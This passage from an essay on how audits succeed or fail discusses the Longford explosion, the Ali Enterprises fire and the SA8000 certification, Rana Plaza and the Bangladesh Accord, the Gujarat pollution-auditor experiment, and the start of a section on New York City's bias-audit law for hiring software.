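| Faults found | Faults missed | Expected explosions | Exploded plants that had passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 10 of 10 |
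| 50 | 50 | 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 90 | 10 | 1 | 1 of 1 |

An inquiry into any of these explosions would correctly report that the auditors had missed the fault, even though the audits in the last row prevented nine explosions out of ten and those in the first row prevented none. Telling them apart would require counting the faults that auditors found, or comparing these plants with similar ones that had no audits. For the same reason, the 2012 fire at the Ali Enterprises factory in Karachi, shortly after it passed a social audit, doesn't by itself show that such audits are useless.

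Hindsight makes the problem worse. Hopkins counts something as a cause if the accident would not have happened without it. This is a reasonable way to look for remedies, though he acknowledges that it involves some speculation, but it does not show how often the same shortcomings exist without causing a disaster. Le Coze and Dupré (2012), in *Is it time, in the process industry, to question the limits*, quote the risk researcher Nick Pidgeon, who observed that the background conditions found before disasters would apply to any modern organisation, successful or not. Twenty years after the explosion, Hopkins made a similar point in *The Long View on Longford*, an interview published by the Institution of Chemical Engineers. He said he saw all sorts of bad practice in companies that made another Longford only a matter of time. He may be right, but if these failings are so common, finding them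 at Longford does little to explain why that plant exploded and others did not.

The case against this particular audit is stronger because it does not depend on the explosion. The HAZOP was missing in April 1998, and the auditors should have noticed that even if GP905 had never failed. But we cannot tell from Longford how typical these auditors were. The Commission heard testimony for 53 days, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Commission blames Esso for Longford disaster*, and audits of plants that don't explode hardly ever get that kind of scrutiny.

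Le Coze and Dupré offer some evidence from fieldwork, mainly in the chemical industry, rather than from a disaster. Many of the safety staff they interviewed said that audits had become routine and that people knew which answers would satisfy the auditors. Process safety staff complained that auditors checked things like pedestrian crossings instead of sensors on the equipment. At one international company, headquarters used audit results to rank its sites. Le Coze and Dupré spent several days at one of these sites and learned that it had a new director, that a younger manager had replaced its experienced safety manager, and that policies on contractors and training had changed. The company's audits, which usually took two or three people two or three days, had covered none of these changes.

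These observations show that audits can miss important changes at plants that have not had an explosion. They don't show how often this happens, or whether plants with better audits have fewer accidents. Le Coze and Dupré also cite a study by Chaplin and Hale of a petrochemical company that used the International Safety Rating System, the scored audit that had failed to improve safety in South African mines. Chaplin and Hale were fairly positive about the system, but thought it suited organisations used to paperwork better than those that constantly have to improvise.

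A near miss at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio also weakens the case for audits. Reviewers from the nuclear industry had judged the plant a high performer before it came within three-eighths of an inch of a loss-of-coolant accident. Le Coze and Dupré suggest that the reviewers may have lacked time or expertise, or had the wrong idea of what to look for. But researchers know about Davis-Besse because it nearly ended in disaster, so it isn't representative of highly rated plants either.

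The American certification study did not cover major accidents. A study that did would need to count warning signs that occur more often than the accidents themselves, such as gas leaks or unplanned shutdowns, recorded in the same way at many plants. Esso's staff rarely reported such events, so the company's records would have made Longford look safe.

### How an audit could have found the hazard

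The simplest method would have been to list the plants at Longford and ask for the HAZOP report on each, which a desk audit could have done. Exxon had told its subsidiaries to carry out these studies on plants more than 20 years old, so the auditors did not need to understand the chemistry to see that gas plant 1 should have had one. They only needed to insist on seeing the completed study, since the budget showed only that one was intended.

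To find the unreported upsets, an auditor would have had to visit the control room. They could have asked an operator when the plant had last shut down unexpectedly, then looked for the incident report. This would have been harder from records alone, because about 70 per cent of the plant's instrument data was on paper charts that operators threw away after use. The auditor might also have noticed how many alarms were active, and that operators had come to regard many of them as a nuisance.

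General interviews about safety would probably not have revealed the hazard, because the staff didn't know about it. Even Esso's operations manager said after the accident that he had not known that losing the oil was dangerous. An auditor would have had to ask operators specifically what they would do if the warm oil stopped, and then notice that they had no good answer and that there was none in the manual. An out-of-date manual did include an instruction to shut down the absorbers, the source of the cold liquid, but it did not explain the danger.

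An auditor would have needed to know the process well to think of that question. Some of the staff whom Le Coze and Dupré interviewed preferred audits by people who did similar jobs at other sites, because those auditors could go straight to the important problems. Allford describes a survey of large multinational companies in which over half used only auditors from other sites in the same business. He warns that such auditors may share the flaws of the people they audit. If an experienced operations manager at Esso did not know the hazard, a colleague from another plant might not have known it either. A HAZOP depends less on someone already suspecting the answer, so the auditors' best chance was to notice that the HAZOP was missing.

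Noticing that the study was missing would not have been enough, because Esso already knew it had not done the study and had still postponed it. The auditors would have had to report this to someone with the power to make Esso do the study, set a deadline and return to check. Exxon might not have insisted, because according to Hopkins it left safety decisions to its subsidiaries. Even a quick response would have left only about six months to complete the study, write procedures and train the operators.

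The Victorian Coroner recommended that Esso's auditors go "hunting for errors", and that the company treat each error found as an achievement. That would make bad news easier to deliver, but Esso would still have decided whether to pay for the remedy. After the disaster, Victoria created a regulator for major hazard sites and required their operators to produce a safety case, a documented argument that they have identified and controlled their major hazards. Hopkins thinks such a requirement would almost certainly have made Esso do the HAZOP, and the regulator, unlike Esso's managers, would not have had to find the money for it.

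## Factory social audits and the Ali Enterprises fire

On 11 September 2012, a fire killed more than 250 workers at Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, Pakistan. Three weeks earlier, the factory had received a certificate under SA8000, an international labour standard that covers health and safety. The certifier says the factory met the standard when auditors visited. But at about the same time, another inspector found a fire exit locked, and a supervisor described how managers made the building look better for visitors.

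Studies of thousands of similar audits have since found that the number of violations in a report depends partly on who wrote it and who paid for it. The best-known alternative, the Bangladesh Accord, sends engineers into factories and publishes what they find.

### How a brand has a factory audited

A clothing brand seldom owns the factories that sew its clothes, so it cannot simply inspect them as Exxon inspected Longford. Instead, it writes a code of conduct or adopts an existing standard, and asks its suppliers to prove that they comply. Social Accountability International (SAI), a non-profit in New York, created one such standard, SA8000, which covers eight areas, including safety, wages, working hours and child labour. SAI leaves inspections to commercial firms, which a related body accredits to audit factories and issue certificates.

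The factory's owner or a brand usually hires the auditor, according to *RINA certifies safety before factory fire in Pakistan*, a case report by the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights (ECCHR), a Berlin legal organisation that works with the victims' families. The owner often knows the date of the visit in advance. Brands increasingly demand a certificate before they place orders, so a factory that fails the audit may lose its customers. An owner who hires the auditor can also look for a lenient one, which Texas schools could not do.

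Audit visits are short. Sedex's *SMETA Corrective Action Plan Report* (2021), which follows a widely used audit format, records that two auditors spent two working days at one factory, where they had to check pay, hours and workers' ages as well as the building. Whoever paid for the audit owns the report, and nobody may pass it to a third party without the owner's permission. These terms give workers no right to read what the auditors wrote about their fire exits.

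### The audit in Karachi

Ali Enterprises had about 2,000 workers and mainly made cheap jeans for KiK, a German discount retailer, according to The New York Times' *Certified Safe, a Factory in Karachi Still Quickly Burned* (2012). A certificate could bring it a subsidy as well as orders. Pakistan's government offered up to 400,000 rupees, then about $4,100, towards the cost of an SA8000 inspection, but paid the full amount only if the factory passed. In 2011 SAI advised the three firms accredited for Pakistan to stop accepting this money unless they could show they were impartial. Two stopped, but the third, the Italian company RINA, had a local partner that kept accepting it.

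RINA certified Ali Enterprises without visiting it. Its local partner, RI&CA, did the inspection. RI&CA's inspections had led to 118 certificates in Pakistan between 2007 and 2012, about five times as many a year as a larger competitor, which had awarded 46 over a period twice as long. The figures do not include factories that failed, so RI&CA may have been lenient or may only have had more customers. Two English monitors who checked on inspectors in Pakistan found the number suspicious, and one of them told SAI. SAI's accreditation arm increased its oversight but took no other action.

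According to records, RI&CA inspected the factory between 25 June and 5 July 2012, and RINA issued the certificate on 20 August. RINA has never released the audit report. According to ECCHR's *OECD complaint against Italian auditor RINA* (2018), the report described several safe and freely available emergency routes and sufficient firefighting equipment. ECCHR also alleges that RI&CA's inspectors never entered the building. RI&CA's owner told The New York Times that his firm had not audited Ali Enterprises, but the police, RINA and the factory's lawyers contradicted him.

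The *Time Line of the Ali Enterprises Case*, published by the labour-rights network Clean Clothes Campaign, summarises what federal investigators found after the fire. The factory had no fire alarms. An illegally built wooden mezzanine burned quickly and blocked the stairs. Both second-floor exits were permanently locked, and grilles covered the windows. A stitching supervisor told The New York Times that managers had put up the grilles to stop theft. He had heard that someone once threw 700 pairs of jeans out of an upstairs window.

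The same supervisor said that managers put up first-aid boxes before inspectors came and put them away afterwards, in case workers stole the contents. Survivors said that they had to lie to auditors about their working conditions or face dismissal. These are examples of preparing for the test and of false reporting. An auditor who arrives on an agreed date and interviews workers inside the factory can easily miss both.

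### What RINA said in its defence

RINA (2018) maintains that Ali Enterprises complied with SA8000 when it was audited but no longer did by the time of the fire, about two months later. It points to a substantial difference between conditions at the audit and those in photographs taken after the fire.

The best evidence against this comes from Abdulrauf Shaikh, an experienced inspector who visited the factory in 2010, 2011 and July 2012 for a European clothing company that was considering placing orders there. On every visit he found a locked fire exit and breaches of the minimum wage. In July, managers showed him forms on which workers had supposedly confirmed receiving safety training. When he asked the workers, they said they had not had the training or signed the forms.

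Shaikh's last visit was in the same month that RI&CA finished its audit. If RI&CA's inspectors really saw open exits, managers had probably unlocked them for the audit. RINA's statement could then be true, but the certificate would have described an unusual day. The missing alarms are harder to explain this way, since a factory has little reason to take down a working alarm system in July or August. An auditor could have found one problem from records alone. Only 268 of the factory's workers were registered with the social security institution, so comparing the payroll with the register would have shown that most workers were missing from the register.

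Shaikh's visits also show that a commercial inspector could find the danger. His client wanted to know whether to start placing orders, while RINA's client wanted a certificate. RINA's favourable audit made it easier for the owners to ignore Shaikh's better one. When he confronted them with his findings, they replied that they were SA8000-certified and did not care whether he passed them. The new certificate had not yet arrived, but Shaikh learned that it was on its way.

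KiK had relied on audits of its own. It says in *Factory Fire in Karachi* (2014) that an independent firm audited the factory four times, most recently in December 2011, "until no fire safety findings were left". A further certification scheme had approved the factory until late 2011. If managers could stage the factory for one announced visit, they could stage it for all of them. Further good reports would therefore add little to the first, though a buyer might reasonably have found their agreement reassuring.

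The cause of the fire is still disputed. In 2020 a Karachi court ruled that it was arson over unpaid extortion money and sentenced two men to death, according to DW's *Pakistan sentences 2 men to death over garment factory fire* (2020). Pakistan's Supreme Court gave both men the benefit of the doubt and acquitted them in June 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *Top court acquits two MQM workers* (2026). People need a way out of a burning building whoever set it alight, though the owners' side had argued early on that no safety regime is meant to deal with sabotage.

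Forensic Architecture, a research group then at Goldsmiths, University of London, tried to estimate how much the exits mattered. Its *Outsourcing risk* describes a simulation of the smoke and the movement of the crowd, first in the real building and then in versions that complied with the law. ECCHR's *The KiK/Pakistan case in Germany* reports that a few more exits, accessible stairways and clear signs would have saved many lives. ECCHR commissioned the simulation for a lawsuit against KiK, so the evidence comes from one side, but the conclusion is not surprising.

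RINA has faced few consequences. Prosecutors in Genoa ended a criminal investigation on the grounds that the audit had been voluntary, according to ECCHR's *After factory fire in Pakistan proceedings against auditor in Italy*. Victims' groups and their supporters also complained to the Italian office that handles disputes under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. The complainants signed a mediated settlement under which RINA would pay $400,000 to survivors and bereaved families, but RINA refused to sign. The office then recommended that RINA make a humanitarian gesture towards the families, without admitting liability. OECD Watch, a network of campaign groups, reports that by August 2022 RINA had given money to a school in Lahore but nothing to the families. RINA also declined to apologise, because it did not believe it had caused or taken part in the accident.

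SAI changed more after the fire. It and its accreditation body barred subcontracted audits in Pakistan and had inspectors make unannounced fire-safety visits to the certified factories there. RINA says the accreditation body also significantly revised how the standard covers fire safety. These changes address much of what went wrong in Karachi, although factories still pay for their own certificates.

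### Rana Plaza and the question nobody asked

On 24 April 2013, an eight-storey building called Rana Plaza collapsed near Dhaka, Bangladesh, and killed 1,134 people. Auditors under the Business Social Compliance Initiative, a large European scheme, had audited two of the clothing factories inside and identified no safety risks. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Social audits in the textile industry* cites this as a failure of social auditing.

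The scheme's defenders replied that its audits had never covered the strength of the building, which is a job for structural engineers. This is a fair defence of the individual auditors but a weaker one of the arrangement, because a brand that read a clean report could easily assume that the workers were safe. In Karachi, the audit covered fire exits, and the auditors missed or ignored the problem. At Rana Plaza, an honest and competent auditor could have completed every item on the list while the building's columns were failing.

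A narrow scope can also protect the auditor in court. Survivors and bereaved families sued the auditor Bureau Veritas in Canada over its work for a retailer that bought from Rana Plaza. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Who Audits the Auditor?*, the courts held that the audit contract limited the firm's duty of care to workers. The workers had no part in writing that contract, and most probably didn't know it existed.

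### What thousands of audits show

The objection that applied to Longford also applies to both of these disasters, because inquiries are held only into factories where something went wrong. Large collections of ordinary audits provide better evidence.

In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 supplier audits to see how the number of reported violations varied with characteristics of the auditors rather than the factories. Auditors recorded fewer violations when they had less training or experience, when one of them had audited the same factory before, when the whole team was male, and when the supplier paid for the audit.

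These results matter because a brand sees only the number of violations that auditors record. If a factory has ten violations and fixes none, a well-trained team might record eight and a less trained team five a year later. The factory would appear to have cut its violations by more than a third, and the brand might reward it with larger orders. If the factory then learned to prefer less trained auditors, its next report would look even better.

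One weakness of the finding on payment is that factories that pay for their own audits may be better run than the rest, in which case they should have fewer violations whoever audits them. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat avoided this problem by assigning the payment arrangements at random.

Sarosh Kuruvilla, a labour scholar at Cornell University, studied whether the information in audits was true. His book *Private Regulation of Labor Standards in Global Supply Chains* (2021) draws on more than 40,000 audits from one auditing company between 2011 and 2017. He found that about 45 per cent of them relied on falsified or unreliable information. The true share is probably higher, since undetected forgeries would have counted as reliable. A typical method of falsification is to keep one set of books with the real working hours and another for the auditor.

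Kuruvilla also found little sign that conditions had improved on average, although brands had spent heavily on codes and audits for two decades. In Bromley and Powell's terms, some of this is a gap between policy and practice, because factories broke the code and hid it. But some brands ran their programmes as designed and still saw little change, which is a gap between means and ends. Factories where workers had both a union and a collective agreement tended to comply better. Unions may not have caused the difference, since well-run factories may also be more willing to deal with them, but the finding is consistent with the idea that it helps to have someone on site every day who can report a locked door.

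People who work in and with the audit industry describe much the same thing. *Social compliance audits and multinational company supply chain* draws on interviews in Bangladesh with brands' own auditors, outside auditors and representatives of suppliers. It concludes that the audits become "ritual strategies" rather than a primary means of advancing workers' rights. Human Rights Watch's *"Obsessed with Audit Tools, Missing the Goal"* (2022) also draws on testimony from auditors, who described too little time, coached workers and pressure to soften their reports. Such interviews can't show how common these problems are, but they are valuable because the auditors had little to gain from criticising their own profession.

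### The case for keeping the audits

Alice Tepper Marlin, who founded SAI, told The New York Times after the Karachi fire that certification had set a minimum standard in countries with weak unions and governments prone to corruption. She warned that scrapping it could drive clothing orders, and the jobs that depend on them, out of Pakistan and Bangladesh. The head of another certification programme objected to publishing bad results. He argued that customers would shun a factory on a public blacklist, and its workers would lose their jobs before the owner had a chance to improve.

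The second argument is stronger. Confidentiality might produce more honest reports, because a factory that expects to lose all its customers over a locked exit has a strong reason to hide that it is locked. Similarly, workers would probably stop being candid in a safety review that decided whether their employer kept its licence. But confidential audits did not produce honest records in the factories that Kuruvilla studied, perhaps because the brand still saw the results and could take its orders elsewhere.

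The warning about lost orders assumes that brands would leave if they had no certificate to show. They might, but this argument is about trade. A worthless certificate could keep the orders equally well for as long as customers believed it.

ECCHR blames the brands as well as the auditors, because the brands demand certificates while pressing suppliers to lower their prices. A factory owner may be able to afford an audit but not new fire doors. Better-trained auditors would report the missing doors more accurately, but the owner would still need the money to install them.

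### The Bangladesh Accord

Three weeks after Rana Plaza collapsed, clothing brands and two international union federations began to sign the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. It differed from a social audit in almost every respect that had mattered in Karachi and at Rana Plaza:

| | Typical social audit | Bangladesh Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who inspects | Commercial social auditors | Fire, electrical and structural engineers |
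| Who hires them | The factory or a single brand | A joint body of brands and unions |
| Who sees the report | Whoever paid, and those they allow | Anyone |
| What happens to faults | A corrective action plan, with further visits | Repairs by a deadline, with further inspections |
| What binds the brand | Usually its own policy | A contract that unions can enforce |

The contract required brands to ensure their suppliers could afford the repairs, and to stop buying from factories that refused to make them. Unions could take a brand to arbitration if it broke the contract, and in 2018 one brand agreed to pay $2.3 million to settle such a case.

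In 2020 the RMG Sustainability Council (RSC), whose board also includes factory owners, took over the inspections in Bangladesh. In one published report, the RSC recorded a path of 86 feet from a compressor room to the point where a person could choose between two exits, 11 feet over the limit, and gave the factory three months to add another exit. A worker or a rival engineer could check that distance with a tape measure. RSC's *Initial Fire Safety Inspection Report* (2023) on another factory states that the inspectors could not verify everything they were told and that the report does not guarantee compliance.

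The Accord reported that it covered more than 1,600 factories and that about 90% of the faults found in its first inspections had been repaired by the end of 2018. A repaired fault is still an output, but it is closer to the outcome than a signed training form, because a door that opens outwards can help people escape a fire. The economists Laurent Bossavie, Yoonyoung Cho and Rachel Heath (2023) compared garment workers with workers in other Bangladeshi industries and found that working conditions in the garment industry improved after Rana Plaza. They could not attribute the improvement to the Accord alone, because North American brands ran a parallel programme and the government raised the minimum wage for garment workers in the same period. Nobody can say how many deaths the repairs prevented, because major factory disasters are so rare that several years without one prove little.

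The Accord's scope was also limited. In July 2017 a boiler exploded at Multifabs, a factory in the programme, and killed 13 people. The engineers had not inspected the boiler because the programme did not then cover boilers. It now does, and International Accord's *Accord Signatory Monitoring Report* (2024) lists them alongside electrical, fire and structural safety. Wages, working hours and child labour remain largely outside the inspections, so the Accord replaces only part of a social audit. It works well for hazards that engineers can measure, but not for problems such as supervisors harassing machinists.

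The International Accord, the successor to the Bangladesh Accord, began work in Pakistan in 2023. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Statement on the twelfth anniversary of the Ali Enterprises fire* credits this to ten years of campaigning by Pakistani and international unions.

### Social audits in supply-chain law

For most of this period the law treated social audits as a private matter, so careless auditors risked little. *Oversight and accountability in the social auditing industry* (Terwindt and Armstrong, 2019) found that certification schemes had limited oversight of audits and limited sanctions for poor ones. German officials who handled a complaint about an audit in Bangladesh raised concerns in 2018 about auditors' technical expertise and methods, according to *Germany Paved the Way for Revamping "Social Audits," Italy Should Follow* (Kashyap, 2018).

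New laws have since given audits a different use. Germany has required large companies to look for human rights abuses in their supply chains since January 2023, and the European Union adopted a directive with similar duties in 2024. Companies will want documents to prove that they looked, and audit reports are convenient evidence. If regulators accepted these reports without question, audits would protect brands from the law much as the certificate protected Ali Enterprises from Shaikh.

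The directive is meant to prevent this. It allows companies to use independent verifiers, who must be free of conflicts of interest and accountable for the quality of their work, but under the 2024 text a company can still be liable after using one. In December 2025, before the duties applied, the European Parliament and the member states agreed to weaken the directive. They limited it to companies with more than 5,000 employees and a turnover above €1.5 billion, postponed the duties until July 2029 and dropped the EU-wide rules on civil liability. Families like those in Karachi will therefore still depend on national law to sue.

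One provision of the 2024 text bears directly on what Short, Toffel and Hugill found. A company that has a small or medium-sized supplier independently verified must normally pay for the verification. But the company, like the supplier, may prefer a report without bad news.

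## An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues had independent engineers repeat some of the measurements, and found that the auditors had wrongly reported 29 per cent of readings as within the legal limit. The economists also ran a two-year trial with the state's pollution regulator, in which about half of the plants no longer chose or paid their auditors. At those plants, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent and pollution fell too.

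The experiment assigned plants to the new scheme at random, so any differences between the two groups at the start should have been due to chance. The clothing factories that paid for their own audits, by contrast, were not chosen at random.

### The rule of 1996

The High Court of Gujarat introduced the audits in 1996 because the state's own inspections seemed to be failing. Plants with a high potential to pollute had to hire an auditor every year. The auditor spent about a day at the plant in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in its waste water and boiler smoke, and reported to the plant and to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. If a plant filed no audit, the Board could close it and cut off its water and electricity. The Board could also close or fine a plant whose audit showed a breach.

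The court tried to keep the auditors honest. They needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, they could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the Board could strike off any who filed false reports. But an auditor could expect to lose a client by reporting high readings and to attract others by gaining a reputation for low ones. Duflo and colleagues quote a former environment minister on a similar weakness in India's environmental impact assessments: "The person who is putting up the project will be preparing the report."

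Audit prices suggest that many auditors did not even take the measurements. Under the old scheme, plants that reported a payment had paid an average of 24,000 rupees, then about $480. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the trial, cost about 40,000 rupees. An auditor who has already agreed on the result with the plant has no reason to pay for laboratory tests.

Auditors, plants and the Board all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable, and the Board gave the reports little more than a formal review. Industry went to court to have the audits abolished, arguing that the Board did not follow them up, but lost, so plants went on buying the reports.

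### What the researchers changed

The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, in 2009 and 2010. The new scheme applied to 233 of them, and the other 240 continued under the old one.

Under the new scheme, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice. A common fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the cost of an average audit and leave a small profit. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings. They measured the same pollutants at the same points in the plant, usually about ten days after the auditor. The colleges were not allowed to audit plants of this kind, so they did not compete with the auditors for clients.

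In the second year, the fee also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average fee was still 45,000 rupees.

Towards the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated measurements at some of the plants under the old scheme. The auditors there did not know their readings might be checked, and the results did not affect their pay, so the researchers could see how accurately they normally reported.

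### Readings just below the limit

The pattern was especially clear for suspended particulate matter, the small particles and droplets in boiler smoke. The legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old scheme, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants were within the limit and that 73 per cent were in a narrow band between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. The engineers found only 19 per cent of plants in that band and 59 per cent above the limit.

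The auditors' readings clustered below the limit, but the engineers' readings did not. Honest auditors could have produced such a cluster if plants had reduced their pollution only as far as the law required, or if industry had persuaded the regulator to set a limit that most plants could just meet. In either case, the engineers' readings would have clustered there too.

The engineers also found more very low readings than the auditors had reported. The auditors had probably written down a figure just below the limit without measuring anything, which made some clean plants look dirtier than they were. Such a figure was probably also less likely to attract the Board's attention than an implausibly good one. Bribery does not explain the missing low readings, because a clean plant gains nothing from a report that it is close to the limit.

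### More truthful reports

The new scheme removed most of the false reports. The percentages below follow from the researchers' estimates for eight air and water pollutants in the last season of the trial:

| | Old scheme | New scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Readings within the limit, according to engineers | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Difference | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

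The new scheme did not improve reporting merely by attracting better auditors. Some firms worked under both schemes at once, 9 out of 42 in the first year and 15 out of 34 in the second. When the researchers compared each firm with itself, its readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance under the new scheme. The same firm would evidently report a breach at one plant and hide one at another, depending on who had hired it and whether anyone would check its work.

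Some false reporting continued under the new scheme. Auditors reported particulate readings in the band just below the limit at 39 per cent of plants, while the engineers reported them at 14 per cent.

### Cleaner water

Accurate reports are an output of the audits, but it matters more whether the plants polluted less. If the auditors had become honest and the plants had gone on polluting as before, the state would have had better records but rivers just as dirty. Few studies of audits have been able to measure that kind of outcome.

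About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups, including those that had filed no audit. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new scheme. The reduction was mainly in water pollutants, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations, although this estimate was only marginally significant. The change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

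Biochemical oxygen demand illustrates the size of the reduction. It is the amount of oxygen microbes use as they break down waste in water, and a high level can leave too little for other life. At plants whose waste water received no further treatment, it averaged 191 milligrams per litre, against a legal limit of 30. If it fell by as much as the average water pollutant, it fell by about 60 milligrams per litre. That drop is twice the limit, but it would still have left the average about 100 milligrams above it.

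The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. Pollution fell mainly at the dirtiest plants, which could cut it a great deal and still be above the limit. The compliance rate therefore reflected little of the real improvement, and an official who judged the scheme by that rate would have concluded that it had hardly worked. In Texas, by contrast, the pass rate rose much faster than learning.

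The dirtiest plants also had the most to lose from an honest audit. A plant slightly above the limit could expect a letter from the Board. When its own inspectors found a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, the Board threatened closure or cut off the plant's electricity in fewer than 10 per cent of cases. For readings more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70 per cent of cases.

A few very dirty plants under the old scheme also account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank from 0.21 to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations but remained statistically significant. They argue that the extreme readings were genuine, because these plants had been in trouble before and their other readings were high too.

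About 30 per cent of the plants filed no audit in a given year, despite the threat of closure. Among plants that did file, the reduction in pollution was smaller and no longer statistically significant. The researchers think the dirtiest plants under the old scheme had avoided filing, which would have kept them out of the figures, like the exempted pupils in Texas.

The researchers tentatively put the cost of the new scheme at $1,300 per plant and the benefit of cleaner air and water at $7,300. They warn that these figures are far from definitive. The cost includes only some of what plants spent on reducing pollution, and it is hard to put a price on the harm the pollution would have done.

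### Which part made the auditors honest

The trial cannot show which part of the new scheme mattered most. The researchers introduced all the parts together because 473 plants were too few to test each part separately.

The higher fee was probably not enough by itself. The researchers estimated that proper measurements would cost an auditor who had been inventing readings about 26,000 rupees more per audit, but the new fee was only 21,000 rupees above the old average. An auditor who started measuring would therefore have earned, on average, about 5,000 rupees less per audit than before, and could have made more by taking the higher fee and continuing to invent readings.

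The accuracy bonus paid the most accurate auditors 17,500 rupees more than the least accurate ones, which is also less than the cost of measuring. Auditors may also have worried that the repeat measurements could get them struck off by the Board or dropped from the scheme.

But the bonus does seem to have helped. Under the new scheme, the pollution auditors reported fell during 2009, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of 2010, when the bonus began. There was no such jump under the old scheme. Actual pollution is unlikely to have risen so suddenly at these plants alone, so the auditors had probably become more truthful. This evidence is weaker than the main results, because the researchers did not randomise when the bonus began and something else may have changed at the same time.

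The repeat measurements also seem to have had an effect of their own. After the engineers checked one of an auditor's clients under the old scheme, that auditor's reports on plants in that scheme became more accurate, presumably because the auditor had realised that such checks were possible there too.

The parts of the scheme probably also depended on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, leniency would attract clients even with occasional checks. If plants were assigned auditors but the fee did not cover the work, auditors would have to skip measurements or lose money. A government that adopted only one part, such as the fixed fee, could not expect the results of the whole scheme.

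### Where a second measurement is harder

The scheme worked partly because someone else could measure the same factory's pollution. Pollution varies from day to day, so one disagreement between an auditor and an engineer proves little, but over many readings a dishonest auditor stands out. A second inspector could check a factory's fire exits in much the same way, if managers did not know about the visit beforehand.

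An auditor's judgement that a gas plant had controlled its major hazards would be harder to check, because two competent and honest people could disagree about it. Paying auditors to agree with a second opinion might then teach them to predict that opinion rather than look for problems.

The new scheme also did not stop plants from preparing for audits. Auditors still arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters on the day and switch them off afterwards.

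Somebody neutral also has to choose and pay the auditors. In Gujarat the researchers did this with money they had raised. A permanent scheme would need a regulator or another body that the plants could not influence to do it. Duflo and colleagues add that results might weaken after two years, for example if the engineers began to collude with the auditors. They suggest assigning an auditor for longer than a year in fields such as company accounts, where auditors need time to get to know a client.

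The trial influenced policy. The Board issued new audit guidelines in January 2015, according to *Innovative regulations to reduce pollution*, a page from the International Growth Centre, which helped fund the research. The guidelines included random assignment, fixed fees or a central fund, and random checks by independent technical staff. But the court's 1996 scheme also had strict rules on paper, so the guidelines are not evidence that audits have improved.

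### Twice as many inspections

The same researchers also tested whether the Board could reduce pollution by inspecting plants more often. In Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, they report a second trial, which ran at the same time as the audit trial. It covered 960 plants, including those in the audit trial. The Board doubled the rate of inspection at half of them, and the researchers had it assign the extra visits at random. These plants complied only slightly more often than the others. (The researchers had left them out when they measured the effect of the audit scheme on pollution, so the extra inspections do not explain that result.)

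The Board's own inspectors concentrated on the plants they expected to be the dirtiest. They might visit these ten times a year, but they visited half of all plants less than once a year. The extra inspections were assigned at random, so they found fewer extreme polluters, and the Board seldom punished smaller breaches severely. Many of these inspections therefore gave plants little reason to change.

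The officials who decided on penalties did not know which plants were due extra visits. According to the *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018), they appear to have treated both groups of plants alike once they had an inspector's findings. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that officials took the extra inspections less seriously.

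The supplement also follows one plant through the Board's files. The Board inspected it in September 2008 and ordered it to close in January 2009, and the plant installed pollution controls 16 days later. Two more inspections followed without any recorded response. In May the Board ordered it to close again, and within eight days the plant had changed its production process. One case proves little, but this plant acted on the closure orders and not on the first three inspections alone. Shortly before the final survey, the researchers also sent some plants a letter reminding them of their duty to meet the limits, and it had no significant effect on pollution.

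To estimate what the extra visits could have achieved, the researchers modelled how the Board chooses plants to inspect and how plants respond. In their simulations, inspections of plants the Board chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections. This figure depends on the model as well as the trial, but it is plausible that the Board's chosen inspections would reduce pollution more, because an inspector who already suspects a plant is more likely to find a breach that the Board will punish.

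Random selection suited the checks on auditors better than it suited inspections of plants. Auditors did not know which readings the engineers would repeat, so they had a reason to report all of them honestly, and a large error at any plant counted against them. A plant slightly above the limit had little to fear even if it was inspected.

The Board's inspectors still often had to guess which plants were dirty, because the Board had poor information. Duflo and colleagues conclude in their 2018 paper that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Honest audits could provide some of the missing information. An auditor visits a plant three times a year, while plants in the inspection trial averaged just over one inspection in the year before the trial began.

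## Bias audits of hiring software in New York City

Since July 2023, employers in New York City that use certain kinds of hiring software have had to get a yearly audit of how the software treats applicants of different sexes and races. They must publish a summary of the results, but the law doesn't set a standard that the results must meet. A few months after the law took effect, researchers searched the websites of 391 employers and found audits from 18. They could not tell how many of the other 373 were breaking the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it applies to them.

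### Tools, auditors and penalties

New York City enacted Local Law 144 in 2021. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, describe it as the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial software. It covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to produce a simple output, such as a score or a recommendation, if the employer uses that output to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion decisions. According to Mondaq's *Navigating New York City's Law On Use Of AI In Hiring*, the law does not cover decisions about pay or dismissal, or software that looks for candidates who have not yet applied.

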